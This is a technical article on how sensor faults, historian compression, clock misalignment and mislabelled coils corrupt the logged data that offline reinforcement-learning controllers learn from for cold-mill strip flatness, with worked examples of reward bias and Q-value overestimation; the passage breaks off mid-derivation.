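# Corrupted sensor data in reinforcement-learning control of industrial processes: the case of steel strip flatness

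## Strip flatness and controllers learned from mill records

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns, from a running score called the reward, which actions lead to good results over time. Factories are an obvious place to try it because they constantly adjust machines and already record the results. A controller can learn from those records without acting on the plant. But the sensors and logging software that produce the records sometimes introduce wrong values, which can cause the controller to misjudge how good its actions are. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to flatness control in cold-rolled steel strip, which has a fast control loop and a lot of logged data.

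### How rolling makes strip flat or wavy

A cold rolling mill thins steel strip at roughly room temperature by squeezing it between two work rolls, with other rolls supporting them from behind. In a doctoral thesis, Spooner (1975) put the zone of contact between the rolls and the strip at 5 to 25 mm long, and the force on a sheet 1,250 mm wide at about 1,000 tonnes, enough to squash and bend the rolls and stretch the frame that holds them.

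Bent rolls leave a gap of uneven height between them. Where the gap is smaller, the strip comes out thinner and therefore longer. Engineers picture the strip as many narrow lengthwise bands, or fibres. Molleda, Usamentiaga and García (2013) explain in *On-Line Flatness Measurement in the Steelmaking Industry* that the industry counts a strip as flat when all its fibres have the same length after rolling. Longer fibres at the edges give wavy edges, and longer fibres in the middle give a centre buckle. These differences in length are minute. On strip 0.8 mm thick, a fibre stretched 0.01% more than its neighbours is also about 0.01% too thin, or 0.08 thousandths of a millimetre.

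Some causes of an uneven gap build up slowly. *Automatic flatness control for cold rolling mills* lists the ground shape of the work rolls, their wear and their expansion with heat. Others, such as the bending and flattening of the rolls under load, exist only while strip is in the gap. Under heavy load the work rolls bow away from the middle of the strip and pinch its edges, which makes the edges longer. In *Finite element analysis-based flatness control and bending force optimization strategy*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated a mill at a rolling force of 25,000 kN, about 2,500 tonnes. Choosing two roll-bending forces together reduced the thickness difference across the strip from 18 to 6 thousandths of a millimetre and almost eliminated the edge waves.

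The unit of flatness is the I-unit, a relative difference in length of one part in 100,000:

F = (ΔL / L) × 10⁵

Here L is the length of a reference fibre and ΔL is how much longer a given fibre is. Suppose an edge fibre is 0.5 mm longer than the average fibre over 5 m of strip. The ratio is 0.0005 / 5 = 0.0001, so the edge is 10 I-units too long. If that excess length forms regular waves half a metre apart, the waves are about 3 mm high from trough to crest.

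In the mill, however, the strip is under tension, and tension pulls waves straight. A fibre that is too long then shows up as a fibre that is too slack. Hooke's law links the two, through Young's modulus E, the ratio of stress to elastic stretch:

size of stress difference = E × F × 10⁻⁵

For steel, E is about 200,000 N/mm², so one I-unit corresponds to 2 N/mm² and 10 I-units to 20 N/mm². This agrees with the steel plants' rule of thumb, reported by Molleda and colleagues, that each N/mm² of line tension hides half an I-unit. On a strip 1,230 mm wide and 0.79 mm thick, a pull of 107 kN gives an average stress of 110 N/mm². The edge fibre in the example would carry only 90 N/mm². By the plants' rule, that tension could hide about 55 I-units, so an operator looking at the moving strip might see nothing wrong.

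### One cycle of the control loop

Cold mills therefore measure stress instead of looking for waves. They usually use a flatness roll, which the strip bends over slightly as it leaves the mill. Sensors inside the roll measure how hard the strip presses on it in each of many zones across the width. A slack zone presses less. The system computes the local stress from the force in each zone, subtracts the average stress, and converts the difference into I-units. ASEA, now ABB, sold the first such roll in 1967. *Shape Control Systems for Sendzimir Steel Mills* (Ringwood, 2000) describes a roll with 31 segments that gives four readings per turn, or one every 25 milliseconds at a strip speed of 10 m/s.

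*Decoupling Adaptive Smith Prediction Model of Flatness Closed-Loop Control and Its Application* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a full control cycle for a working six-high mill, which has three rolls above the strip and three below. Every 50 milliseconds, the control program takes the readings from all zones and reduces them to three numbers: how far the profile slopes from edge to edge (the primary component), curves like a bowl (the quadratic) and ripples in a more complicated symmetrical shape (the quartic). It subtracts these from their target values and uses the errors to compute an adjustment for each actuator, which the hydraulic system carries out.

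Different actuators correct different errors. Tilting lowers one end of a roll relative to the other, by up to 0.15 mm either way on this mill, and corrects a slope. Roll bending uses hydraulic force on the ends of the rolls to change their curve, and it corrects symmetrical errors such as wavy edges. Work-roll bending strongly affects both the quadratic and the quartic component, in opposite directions, so correcting one can worsen the other unless the intermediate rolls bend as well. Roll shifting slides the intermediate rolls along their axis, up to 200 mm either way. It also corrects symmetrical errors, but it wears the rolls. In *Decoupling Strategy and Mechanism-intelligent Model of Non Square Flatness Control System*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2021) therefore shift the rolls only if, with both bending systems close to their limits, the shift still needed would exceed a threshold of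 0.5 to 1 mm.

Zone cooling works more locally. Many mills spray coolant on the work rolls through rows of nozzles, and the mill builder Primetals Technologies lists this cooling among the actuators its flatness system controls. More coolant on one zone shrinks the roll there, which opens the gap slightly, so the strip under it stretches less. The usual reason for needing zone cooling, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Making Metal Strip-Stock Flatter*, is that the strip is generally hottest in the middle, so the rolls swell unevenly.

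The effect of these corrections is not measured immediately, because the strip has to travel from the roll gap to the flatness roll. The delay is the distance divided by the speed. On the mill of Song and colleagues, the distance is 2.0 m and the normal speed is 5.0 to 13.3 m/s, which gives a delay of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. At 10 m/s the delay is 0.2 seconds, or four control periods, so the controller has to act several more times before the flatness roll measures the effect of its first adjustment. A controller that does not account for this corrects the same error repeatedly and overshoots. The delay also changes with the mill's speed. *Flatness Control Strategy Based on Delay Compensation for Cold Rolling Mill* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) handles this by switching the control mode when the delay changes.

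The standard remedy is a predictor, a small model of the mill that estimates the effect of adjustments whose results have not yet reached the roll. How well it works depends on the model's accuracy. In simulations by Song and colleagues, the predictor removed the overshoot when the model was exact. Large overshoots returned when the actuators were 40% stronger than the model assumed, and corrections were slow when they were 40% weaker. An adaptive version did better in both cases and held flatness within 5 I-units on the real mill.

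Keeping such models accurate takes a lot of work. Ringwood's mill runs about 3,000 rolling schedules, and the parameters of its model change by up to 300% between them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Research on dynamic flatness feedback control strategy*, note that mills determine the strength of each actuator in advance and then hold it constant, although the equipment changes during production. These difficulties explain much of the appeal of a controller that learns. Deng, Sierla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for industrial process control*, argue that conventional controllers are hard to upgrade because doing so requires combined knowledge of control, mechanical engineering and materials. They formulate flatness control as a reinforcement-learning problem instead.

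### The loop as a learning problem

At each step the controller observes a *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*. For flatness control the state would include the flatness error in each zone, the present positions of the actuators, and the speed, thickness and tension of the strip. Because of the delay it should also include the last few adjustments. Otherwise two situations that look identical to the controller, one with a large correction already on its way and one without, would call for different actions. The action is the set of changes to tilt, bending, shift and cooling. A typical reward is a penalty on the remaining error, with a smaller penalty on movement to spare the machinery:

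r = −(average size of the flatness error, in I-units) − λ × (size of the adjustment)

The constant λ sets the weight given to wear. The record of one step, called a *transition*, consists of the state, action, reward and next state, written (s, a, r, s′).

A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. To judge a policy by the next reward alone would be a mistake, since in a mill with a delay of four steps the next reward has almost nothing to do with the present action. The learner instead adds up all future rewards, multiplying each by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for every step it lies ahead:

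r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (Nievas, Espinosa-Leal and colleagues, 2025) uses γ = 0.99 for a different metal-forming process. At that value, a reward four steps away keeps 96% of its weight, and one a hundred steps away (five seconds, at 50 milliseconds a step) keeps 37%. With γ = 0.5, the reward four steps away would keep about 6%, and the results of the learner's adjustments would barely affect what it learns.

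The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the learned estimate of this discounted total for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Nobody can observe an endless sum, so learning relies on a consistency condition, the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the action the policy chooses in the next state. The value of an action now equals the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Take a transition in which the average error is 6 I-units, and leave out the penalty for wear, so that r = −6. Suppose that from the next state on, the policy would hold the error at 4 I-units indefinitely. The value of that next state is −4 / (1 − 0.99) = −400, and the value of the action is −6 + 0.99 × (−400) = −402. In training, the program goes through the transitions again and again and nudges Q until the two sides agree as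 nearly as possible. It then improves the policy by moving it towards actions with higher Q.

The next state's value in this calculation is itself an estimate, which the program learned from other transitions. So a change to one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

### Why learn from the log

In textbook reinforcement learning, the learner gathers its own transitions by trial and error, which is poorly suited to a mill. At 10 m/s, each second of a bad experiment affects 10 m of strip, and strip with poor flatness can vibrate or break further down the line. Nievas and colleagues describe the same obstacles in manufacturing generally: safety, limited room to explore, and the fact that a physical plant produces experience no faster than it runs. The common alternative is to train in a simulator, but even a well-calibrated one differs from the plant, and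 a policy can come to depend on the differences. Deng, Sierla and colleagues (2023) avoid simulators for this reason in *Offline reinforcement learning for industrial process control*. They argue that a policy learned directly from the data is potentially safer and more accurate, because simulators contain simplifications that introduce bias.

In this third route, *offline reinforcement learning*, the program learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, with no trials on the plant. Mills have the data for this. In the plant trial by Song and colleagues, the flatness computer stored a profile every 50 milliseconds and the factory's data system stored the actuator adjustments every millisecond. One transition per profile gives 72,000 transitions per hour of rolling.

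Those transitions depend on the *behaviour policy*, which is the existing controller and operators whose actions the records contain. It need not be a single consistent rule. Ruan (2021), studying a process that casts steel strip directly between two rolls, observed that each operator adjusted the roll force in their own way during start-up. Such variation is useful because a learner can only compare actions that somebody took. If no operator ever used high bending force on thin, wide strip, the log doesn't show what would happen, and the Q-function's estimate has no data behind it. Some of these estimates will be too high, and the learner will favour those actions because it selects for high Q. Without trials on the plant, it gets no new data to correct the error.

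The underlying problem is *distribution shift*, the gap between the states and actions in the records and those the new policy will produce. Nievas and colleagues tested its effect by training controllers for press hardening, in which a press shapes and cools hot metal sheet, on five data sets that ranged from no random exploration to a great deal. Offline learning could improve on the behaviour policy, but its success depended heavily on how good and how exploratory that policy had been. Production logs probably contain little exploration, which makes them less useful for training, because a mill pays its operators to make flat strip rather than to experiment.

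In their press-hardening example, the reward is a small penalty for each second of cycle time, plus a penalty of 10,000 if the finished part is hotter than 160 °C. A single thermometer reading therefore determines whether the large penalty is recorded. Readings from a flatness roll have a similarly large effect on a mill's records, because they go into the state, the reward and the next state of every transition. The mill builder Sendzimir, in *Control of Quarter Buckle on Sendzimir 20-High Mills*, considers flatness measurement a largely solved problem but mentions frequent discrepancies between instrument readings and the flatness later found on the strip.

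An offline learner cannot roll the strip again to check the records. If some of them are wrong, what does the controller learn from them, and how much damage could it do once it runs the mill? Is it better to repair the data, change the learning algorithm, or restrict what the controller may do?

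## How errors enter rolling-mill records

Errors can enter a mill's records at the flatness roll, or later, when software stores and assembles the readings. Even small errors matter, because a false reading of 5 I-units is as large as the worst flatness error that Song and colleagues' adaptive controller allowed. Judging by their makers' figures, the rolls themselves seem accurate enough. ABB's *Solid measuring rolls for every application* gives a typical accuracy of 0.5 I-units, depending on the installation, and BFI, a German research institute that designs flatness rolls, claims 1.0. Larger errors come from the way the strip lies on the roll, the strip's temperature, and faults that develop in service.

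### Errors at the flatness roll

The edge of the strip rarely lines up with the edge of a measuring zone, as the consultancy Innoval (2018) points out, so the strip presses on only part of the sensor's width in the outermost zone. The software calculates the stress there by dividing the force by the width the strip covers, which means it needs to know where the edge is. If it assumes that the strip covers 13 mm of a 26 mm zone, but the strip has wandered sideways and covers only 12 mm, the computed stress is 8% too low. At the average stress of 110 N/mm² used earlier, that is about 4 I-units of edge wave that doesn't exist. At the opposite edge the strip covers 1 mm more than the software assumes, so the computed stress is too high, and the two errors together look like a slope that calls for tilting. The error grows as the covered width shrinks. With 5 mm assumed and 4 mm covered, it is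 11 I-units. BFI's sensors also measure the position of the strip edge, so the software doesn't have to assume it.

Wide zones cause a different error at the strip edge, because each zone gives one average for its whole width. The earliest commercial rolls had zones of 75 or 100 mm. Innoval modelled the stress in thin, fast-rolled strip and found that readings from 75 mm zones would not show a problem at the edge. Modern zones of 26 or 52 mm reduce this error but don't remove it.

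Temperature may cause the largest error. Steel expands as it warms, and Molleda and colleagues report that plants use a rule of thumb of one I-unit per degree Celsius. If the middle of the strip is hotter than the edges when it crosses the flatness roll, the middle is longer at that moment, and the roll registers a centre buckle. A controller that removes this buckle makes the middle too short, so the strip has wavy edges once it cools.

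Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of transient heat source and coupling temperature field during cold strip rolling*, simulated a mill with five sets of rolls in a row. The temperature difference across the strip grew from 5.4 °C at the first set to 23.5 °C at the last, which by the rule of thumb is more than 20 I-units. A mill can compensate by rolling the hot strip to a suitably uneven target profile, but this requires knowing the temperatures. Yang and colleagues report that non-contact thermometers are often off by more than 20 °C in cold rolling. Only temperature differences across the strip matter, so an error that was the same across the whole width would cancel, but dust and water vapour affect these thermometers and may vary across the strip.

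In the simulations, the temperature difference also grew with rolling speed and shrank when the coolant removed heat faster. Speed is part of the state and cooling is part of the action, so this error changes with the variables the controller is learning about. If more coolant on one zone changes the reading, part of that change could come from cooling the strip rather than from a change in the shape of the roll gap. *Compensation Model for Shape Measuring of Cold Strip Rolling* (2010) treats temperature differences and edge errors as unavoidable influences that a mill has to correct by calculation.

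The continuous steel surface of a seamless roll avoids marking the strip, but it also passes some of the load on one zone to the sensors beside it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling and Application of Signal Decoupling of Adjacent Channels*, loaded the 57 zones of such a roll one at a time. The sensors on either side picked up about 15% of the load, and those one place further out about 0.8%. Middle zones pick up load from both sides and the outermost zone from only one, so on these figures evenly loaded strip would make the outermost zone read about 12% lower than the middle ones, which looks like wavy edges. Yu and colleagues calculated from theory that this effect would produce false edge waves of about 4 I-units on flat strip, and errors of 10 to 13 I-units at an edge under uneven loads. The theory overstated the coupling they later measured, so these figures may be too high.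 Rolls made of separate rings largely avoid the problem because narrow gaps isolate the rings from each other.

The measuring roll also bends under the pull of the strip, and its surface wears. Where the surface sits lower, the strip takes a slightly shorter path, stretches less and reads as slack. Rough geometry suggests that this effect is small. If the strip turns through 8° as it passes over the roll, as on the mill of Yu and colleagues, a dip of 0.1 mm shortens the path by about 0.014 mm, or 0.3 I-units over 5 m of strip. Bending can also strain the sensors inside the roll and add a false signal. Engineers have built models to correct for deflection, including one by Liu, Zhang and Wang in *Deflection compensation model for flatness measuring roll*.

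Sensors can drift or fail. ABB claims that the sensitivity of its sensors does not drift. If a channel did drift 5% low, its zone would appear about 2.7 I-units too long at a tension of 110 N/mm². When a channel fails outright, the control system can estimate the missing value from the other zones, and Yu and colleagues cite a method for this. The estimate lets the mill keep running, but it can't show a local defect that only the failed sensor would have measured. If the log stores the estimate like any other reading, anyone who later trains a controller on that log can't tell that the value was estimated.

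### Errors in the logging system

Factories usually archive their readings in a database called a historian, and many historians save space by discarding values. According to AVEVA, the PI historian keeps only the points it needs to redraw the signal with straight lines. It uses a method called swinging-door compression, which sets two pivot points a fixed distance above and below the last archived value. It draws a line from each pivot so that all the readings since that value lie between the two lines. These lines are the "doors", which swing open as readings arrive. Once they have opened wider than parallel, no single straight line fits the readings closely enough, so the historian archives the previous reading and starts again from there. Software later fills in the discarded values by interpolating between the archived ones.

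Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, tested compression on three uncompressed flow signals that the oil company BP had recorded every 10 seconds. When they kept one value in ten, the rebuilt signals varied less than the originals and had slightly different averages. One signal oscillated about once every 20 samples, and the rebuilt version missed part of that oscillation. A flatness controller that overshoots because of a four-step delay would oscillate about as fast, roughly once every 16 samples, so heavy compression could hide the overshooting. The discarded part of each signal was also correlated with the part that remained, so treating the loss as random noise would be wrong.

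As a rough rule, Thornhill and colleagues accept compressed data, with caution, if the data historian has kept at least one value in three. Only five of 21 signals from a chemical company met this standard. For the worst signal, the historian had kept about one value in 94.

More recent experiments suggest that ordinary settings still break this rule. Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, compressed an artificial signal of 1,000 points. Their "conservative" setting, a threshold of 10% of the signal's standard deviation, kept 169 points. They also report that compression understated the standard deviation by 8% and, at aggressive settings, hid 35% of brief anomalies. Some of their prediction models did better on compressed data, but a smoothed signal is easier to predict, so this is weak evidence of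 how well the models would predict the real one.

With a compression threshold of 1 I-unit, which would probably seem harmless to whoever set it, the archive might not record the effect of an adjustment that moved an edge reading by 0.8 I-units. Sampling also loses data. GE's *Evaluate and Control Data Compression* advises users to limit data flow through the collection rate as well as compression. A historian that collects once a second would keep one in twenty of the flatness profiles that a 50-millisecond loop produces.

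Compression leaves straight segments in the data. Along each segment, the change from one value to the next is constant, so counting the places where it stays constant gives an estimate of how much the historian discarded. Exporting the data at a coarser interval makes this estimate too low. In an example from Thornhill and colleagues, a historian keeps 5 of 120 ten-second samples, or one in 24. When the data are exported at one-minute intervals, the historian appears to have kept one in four.

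Interpolation also fills longer gaps, such as those from a network failure, where the errors can be much larger. Suppose the flatness error is 2 I-units before a one-second gap and 6 after it, because of a sudden disturbance halfway through. The filled-in record shows a steady rise that begins half a second before the disturbance. Each filled-in value depends on the reading after the gap, so a learner trained on the log gets information that no controller could have had at the time.

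Clock errors leave the recorded values intact but pair adjustments with the wrong flatness profiles. If the clocks on the flatness computer and the adjustment logger differ by 100 milliseconds, each adjustment is matched with a profile from two control cycles earlier or later. If the clocks differ by 250 milliseconds and an adjustment actually takes 200 milliseconds to show up in the flatness measurements, the flatness could appear to change before the adjustment that changed it.

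The travel delay can lead to a similar mistake. Someone preparing the data may shift the flatness readings back in time to pair each adjustment with its effect, but a fixed shift is right at only one speed. On the mill of Song and colleagues, a shift that suits 10 m/s would, at 5 m/s, pair each adjustment with a reading taken four cycles too early. The distance to the roll also differs between mills. On the mill Yang and colleagues studied, it is 5 m, which means a delay of ten cycles at 10 m/s.

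Finally, data can be recorded under the wrong coil. On a stainless-steel mill that ABB describes, a tracking function follows each coil through the mill and attaches the right data to it. If tracking slips by one coil, the readings are matched with another coil's width, thickness, steel grade and perhaps flatness target. A wrong width also causes errors in the edge-zone correction. One slip affects many records, because a 3 km coil takes five minutes to roll at 10 m/s and yields 6,000 transitions.

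### What each error does to a transition

The table assumes that the state is the one described earlier plus the coil's width, and that a program computes the reward from the profile in the next state.

| Error | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Did the old controller receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly covered edge zone | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | yes |
| Temperature difference across the strip | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | yes |
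| Load spreading to neighbouring sensors | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | yes |
| Roll deflection and wear | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | yes |
| Dead or drifting channel | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | yes |
| Compression | wrong | wrong if compressed | wrong | wrong | no |
| Interpolated gap | wrong | wrong if missing | wrong | wrong | no, unless the control system filled the gap itself |
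| Misaligned clocks | past adjustments from the wrong moment | from the wrong moment | movement penalty from the wrong moment | past adjustments from the wrong moment | no |
| Wrong delay correction in the data | correct | correct | result of another action | result of another action | no |
| Mislabelled coil | wrong dimensions | correct | wrong if the target differs | wrong dimensions | only if the live system had the wrong label too |

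Errors at the roll affect three parts of the transition together, as the example of a single dead sensor shows. On a roll with 31 zones, perfectly flat strip might have a stress of 110 N/mm² everywhere. If one sensor reads zero and nothing compensates for it, that zone appears about 53 I-units too long. The zero also lowers the average that the system subtracts from every zone, so each of the other 30 appears about 1.8 I-units too short. The average size of the error across the zones is 3.4 I-units, and the reward, leaving out the penalty for movement, is −3.4 instead of 0.

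The false profile goes into the state. Fifty milliseconds later the sensor is still dead, so the next state contains the same false profile, and the program computes the reward from it. Recomputing the reward from the next state would not reveal the error, because all three values are wrong but consistent, and the result is −3.4 again. Even a single-cycle glitch affects two transitions, since the false profile is the next state of one and the state of the following one. Dogru (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Process Control Under Sensory Uncertainty*, warns that sensor noise in the reward can permanently worsen the policy.

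### Errors the old controller acted on and errors of storage

When the roll gives a false reading, the old controller acts on it and changes the steel. Yu and colleagues report that on their mill, without a correction for the load that spreads between sensors, the system registers waves at both edges and keeps raising the bending force to remove them. Because the edges were already fine, the added force causes excessive waves down the middle of the strip. The logged flatness error shrinks and the reward improves while the real strip gets worse.

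A storage error does not affect the steel, because it alters the record after the controller has received the true reading. For example, an edge reading might jump by 1.5 I-units for two cycles, and the controller might respond by increasing the bending. A data historian with a 2 I-unit threshold for recording changes may discard the jump but keep the adjustment, so the log shows an adjustment with no apparent cause.

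Comparing the data with another copy, such as the flatness computer's own files, may reveal a storage error. An error at the roll is in every copy, so finding it requires an independent measurement of the strip. Even that may be inconclusive, because Molleda and colleagues note that coiling and temperature changes alter the strip after the roll has measured it, so later measurements don't always match.

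If the old controller followed a known rule, engineers can apply that rule to the logged readings and compare the results with the logged actions. If they match, the readings are probably the ones the controller received, even if they were inaccurate. A mismatch may mean that the data changed in storage, but manual intervention by an operator would also cause one.

Whether an error comes from the sensor or the archive also affects the readings a new policy will receive on the mill. A worn or badly corrected measuring roll may keep giving the same false readings that were in the training data. Archive compression does not change the live signal, so a policy trained on smoothed records would receive unsmoothed readings in operation.

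Deliberate tampering can target either the sensor's signal or the stored files. Altering the signal corrupts both the log and the running controller's input, and the effect on the strip may reveal the tampering. Editing the stored files affects only the controllers that later learn from them. Physical faults often leave a pattern, such as one zone that always reads low, but a person can choose which records to change and keep each change small enough to pass for noise.

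## How sensor errors distort the learned values

False readings change the recorded rewards, which distorts the Q-function's estimates for earlier states as well. The learner then picks the action with the highest estimated value, which is often an overestimate. The old controller also reacted to the false readings, which can make its adjustments look more effective than they were. The calculations below are original illustrations with round numbers, not measurements from a mill. To keep them short, they treat flatness as a single number f, in I-units, instead of a profile across the strip.

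### Noise and offsets in the reward

Suppose the reward is minus the square of the flatness reading, which is easier to work with than the average size used earlier. The reading is the true flatness f, plus a fixed offset b, plus random noise that averages zero and has variance s². Then:

expected reward = −(f + b)² − s²

The noise lowers the reward by s² whatever the strip is like, so it doesn't change which action looks best. The offset does, because the reward now peaks at f = −b instead of f = 0. With an offset of 3 I-units and noise with a standard deviation of 2 (so s² = 4), the averages are:

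| True flatness (I-units) | Reward without errors | Average recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −36 | −13 |
| −3 | −9 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | −13 |
| 3 | −9 | −40 |

A learner trained on these rewards would steer towards strip that is 3 I-units off, and would assign flat strip no higher a value than strip that is 6 I-units off. More records would make these averages more precise but would not correct them.

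The noise is harmless here only because it is equally strong everywhere. If its standard deviation were 2 I-units at low coolant flow and 3 at high flow, the average reward for equally flat strip would be 5 lower at high flow, which would wrongly bias the learner against using coolant.

The effect of noise also depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is minus the absolute value of the reading, rather than minus its square, noise with a standard deviation of 2 I-units gives perfectly flat strip an average reward of −1.6 and strip that is 2 I-units off an average of −2.3. The difference in reward between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.7. Flat strip still earns the highest average reward, but a penalty on movement could now outweigh the benefit of correcting a small error.

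A reward with a threshold is even more sensitive to sensor errors. In the press-hardening example of Nievas and colleagues, a part hotter than 160 °C receives a penalty of 10,000. If the thermometer had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a good part at 158 °C would read as too hot 16% of the time and receive an average false penalty of about 1,600. *Q-learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Misclassified Binary Outcome* (2024) examines a similar problem in medicine, where records sometimes show the wrong one of two possible outcomes. Ignoring these errors severely biased the estimates and could change the recommended treatment.

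*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes ordinary noise from corruption that makes the recorded reward wrong on average. It proves that if any kind of corruption is possible, no learner can be relied on. Every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which good states are bad and the corruption is reversed, so both worlds produce the same recorded rewards. Similarly, a mill's readings of zero could come from an accurate roll and flat strip, or from a roll that reads 3 I-units high and a fibre that is 3 I-units too short. Telling these apart takes outside information, such as a separate check of the strip.

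*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) shows that a learner can detect false rewards and work around them if they are sufficiently "spiky", and demonstrates this in two simple grid worlds. A one-cycle glitch might meet that condition, but a constant offset would not, because it makes no record stand out from its neighbours.

### How errors reach earlier states

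If every reward from now on contains the same error d, the errors add up just as the rewards do:

d + γd + γ²d + … = d / (1 − γ)

A constant error d in the reward at every step shifts the learned value by d/(1 − γ), which is 100d at γ = 0.99. The dead sensor described earlier lowered the reward by 3.4 at each step, so it would lower the learned value by 340 if the fault never ended. A fault that lasted 100 steps, or five seconds, would lower it by about 215.

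A sensor error can change how the learner ranks actions only if it affects some actions more than others. Suppose one tilt setting makes the strip wander slightly, so that a partly covered edge zone adds 0.5 I-units to the average error while that setting is in use. The learner would then assign the setting a value 50 lower than that of an equally good one.

Errors also spread through the Bellman equation, because the target for each estimate (the right-hand side of the equation) includes the estimate for the next state. This is called *bootstrapping*. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the next state's estimate is wrong by 100, the target is wrong by 99, the target one step earlier by 98, and the target a hundred steps back by 37. States recorded accurately before a fault began can therefore end up with wrong values. The error is smaller if only some of the transitions from a state lead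 to the one with the wrong estimate, because the learner averages over them.

Even a small share of transitions into a dead-sensor state can distort the value of normal rolling. Suppose the learned values are −400 for normal rolling and −740 for the dead-sensor state, and 1% of the transitions out of normal rolling lead to the dead-sensor state. With a discount factor of 0.99, these transitions lower the average target by 0.99 × 0.01 × 340, or about 3.4, the same effect as an error of −3.4 in every recorded reward. If the 1% share applies at every step and the value of the dead-sensor state stays at −740, the value of normal rolling falls to about −570.

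*Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) gives the general formula for the error in a policy's estimated value. Apart from errors about the starting state, this error is the sum, over all steps, of errors in the reward and errors in the predicted next state. Reward errors are added unchanged, while next-state errors are weighted by the values of the states involved. Because those values are long sums of rewards, a few wrong next states can distort the estimate as much as many wrong rewards.

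An experiment in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) fits this formula. The researchers added random noise of about one standard deviation to 30% of the transitions in recorded data from simulated robots. On a one-legged hopping robot, noise in the rewards barely changed the distribution of the targets. Noise in the next states produced many more extreme targets, and performance generally fell as the extremes grew. But the researchers disturbed states and next states independently and used random noise, which largely averages out. A faulty flatness roll gives wrong values for the state, reward and next state together, so an offset could have a larger effect than the reward noise did in this experiment.

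Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they work out rules for a series of treatments. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (Spicker and Wallace, 2019) describes a method that starts with the last treatment and works backwards. At each stage, it calculates how the patient would have done if all later treatments had been the best available, and uses the result as the outcome for the stage before. If the calculation relies on a noisy measurement, the error enters the earlier stage as well.

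Sensor error at a later step doesn't always increase the bias in the values learned for earlier steps. Liu and He (2024), in *Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Replicated Observations Available for Error-prone Covariates*, simulated patients who each received two treatments, whose effects depended on a quantity measured with random error. When they raised the standard deviation of the error at the second treatment from 0.5 to 0.9, the bias in the corresponding effect at the first treatment stayed at about 0.20, probably because they generated the measurements for the two stages independently. Flatness readings 50 milliseconds apart are closely related and often share the same fault, so this result may not apply to a mill.

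Bootstrapping can bias the values even when every reading is accurate. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, examine learners that adjust both sides of the Bellman equation to minimize the average squared difference between them. Part of that difference is random because the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. The learner can reduce this part by making the next states' values more alike than they really are. Sensor noise adds to the randomness, so it probably makes the problem worse.

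The usual remedy is to hold the next state's estimate fixed while adjusting the current state's estimate. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the bias was most pronounced when the evaluated policy was close to the one that had produced the data. For very different policies, distribution shift and the limits of the model also caused errors, and the simple method that ignores the bias was competitive. Holding the estimate fixed does not correct a false reading in the reward or the state.

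### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

Suppose two actions are equally good, and the learner's estimates of their values have independent random errors with standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger one is too high on average, because it equals the midpoint of the two estimates, which is unbiased, plus half the difference between them. If the errors are normally distributed, half the difference averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With ten equally good actions, the highest estimate is on average about 1.54σ too high.

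In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the target uses the highest estimate in the next state, so it includes this bias, and bootstrapping passes the bias back to earlier states. If the estimates had new, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, the total bias at γ = 0.99 would be about 56.

*A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) shows that even if the initial errors average zero, the expected error is zero or positive at every later step. It also finds that overestimation can grow each time the algorithm takes the maximum over action values, especially when there are many actions. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) concludes that any kind of estimation error can produce an upward bias.

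*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a test that added zero-mean random noise to the next state's values. The learned values settled above the correct ones when the target used the highest of these noisy values, but the noise had little effect when the target used the average over the actions the policy would choose. Estimating the value of a fixed policy therefore largely avoids this bias. Improving the policy brings the bias back because it shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates.

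Overestimation is worst for actions with few records in a mill's log. Suppose two bending settings are equally good, and the error in a single record has a standard deviation of 10 for both. If operators used one setting 400 times and the other four times, the errors in the averages have standard deviations of 0.5 and 5. The rare setting has the higher average half the time, and when it does, its estimated value is about 4 too high on average. Sensor noise increases this overestimate by adding to the scatter between records.

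The learner also tends to select settings whose rewards were inflated by faults that make the strip look flatter than it is. If a mill fills in a dead sensor channel using readings from neighbouring channels, for example, a local buckle can disappear from the record, and the settings in use at the time get higher rewards than they should. A fault that made the strip look worse would lower the rewards instead, and the learner might miss a good setting.

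*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) reduces the bias by training several Q-functions, taking their lowest estimate for each action, and then picking the action for which this value is highest. The lower of two independent estimates is 0.56σ too low on average, just as the higher is 0.56σ too high. Using more Q-functions can therefore turn overestimation into underestimation. The method did well on small problems with noisy rewards and on several standard benchmarks, but it depends on the Q-functions having different errors.

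### Why adjustments can look too effective

The old controller reacted to noise as well as to the strip, which can mislead a learner about how strong the actuators are. Leave out the travel delay, and suppose an adjustment u changes the flatness by gu before the next reading, while a random disturbance w also acts on the strip:

f′ = f + gu + w

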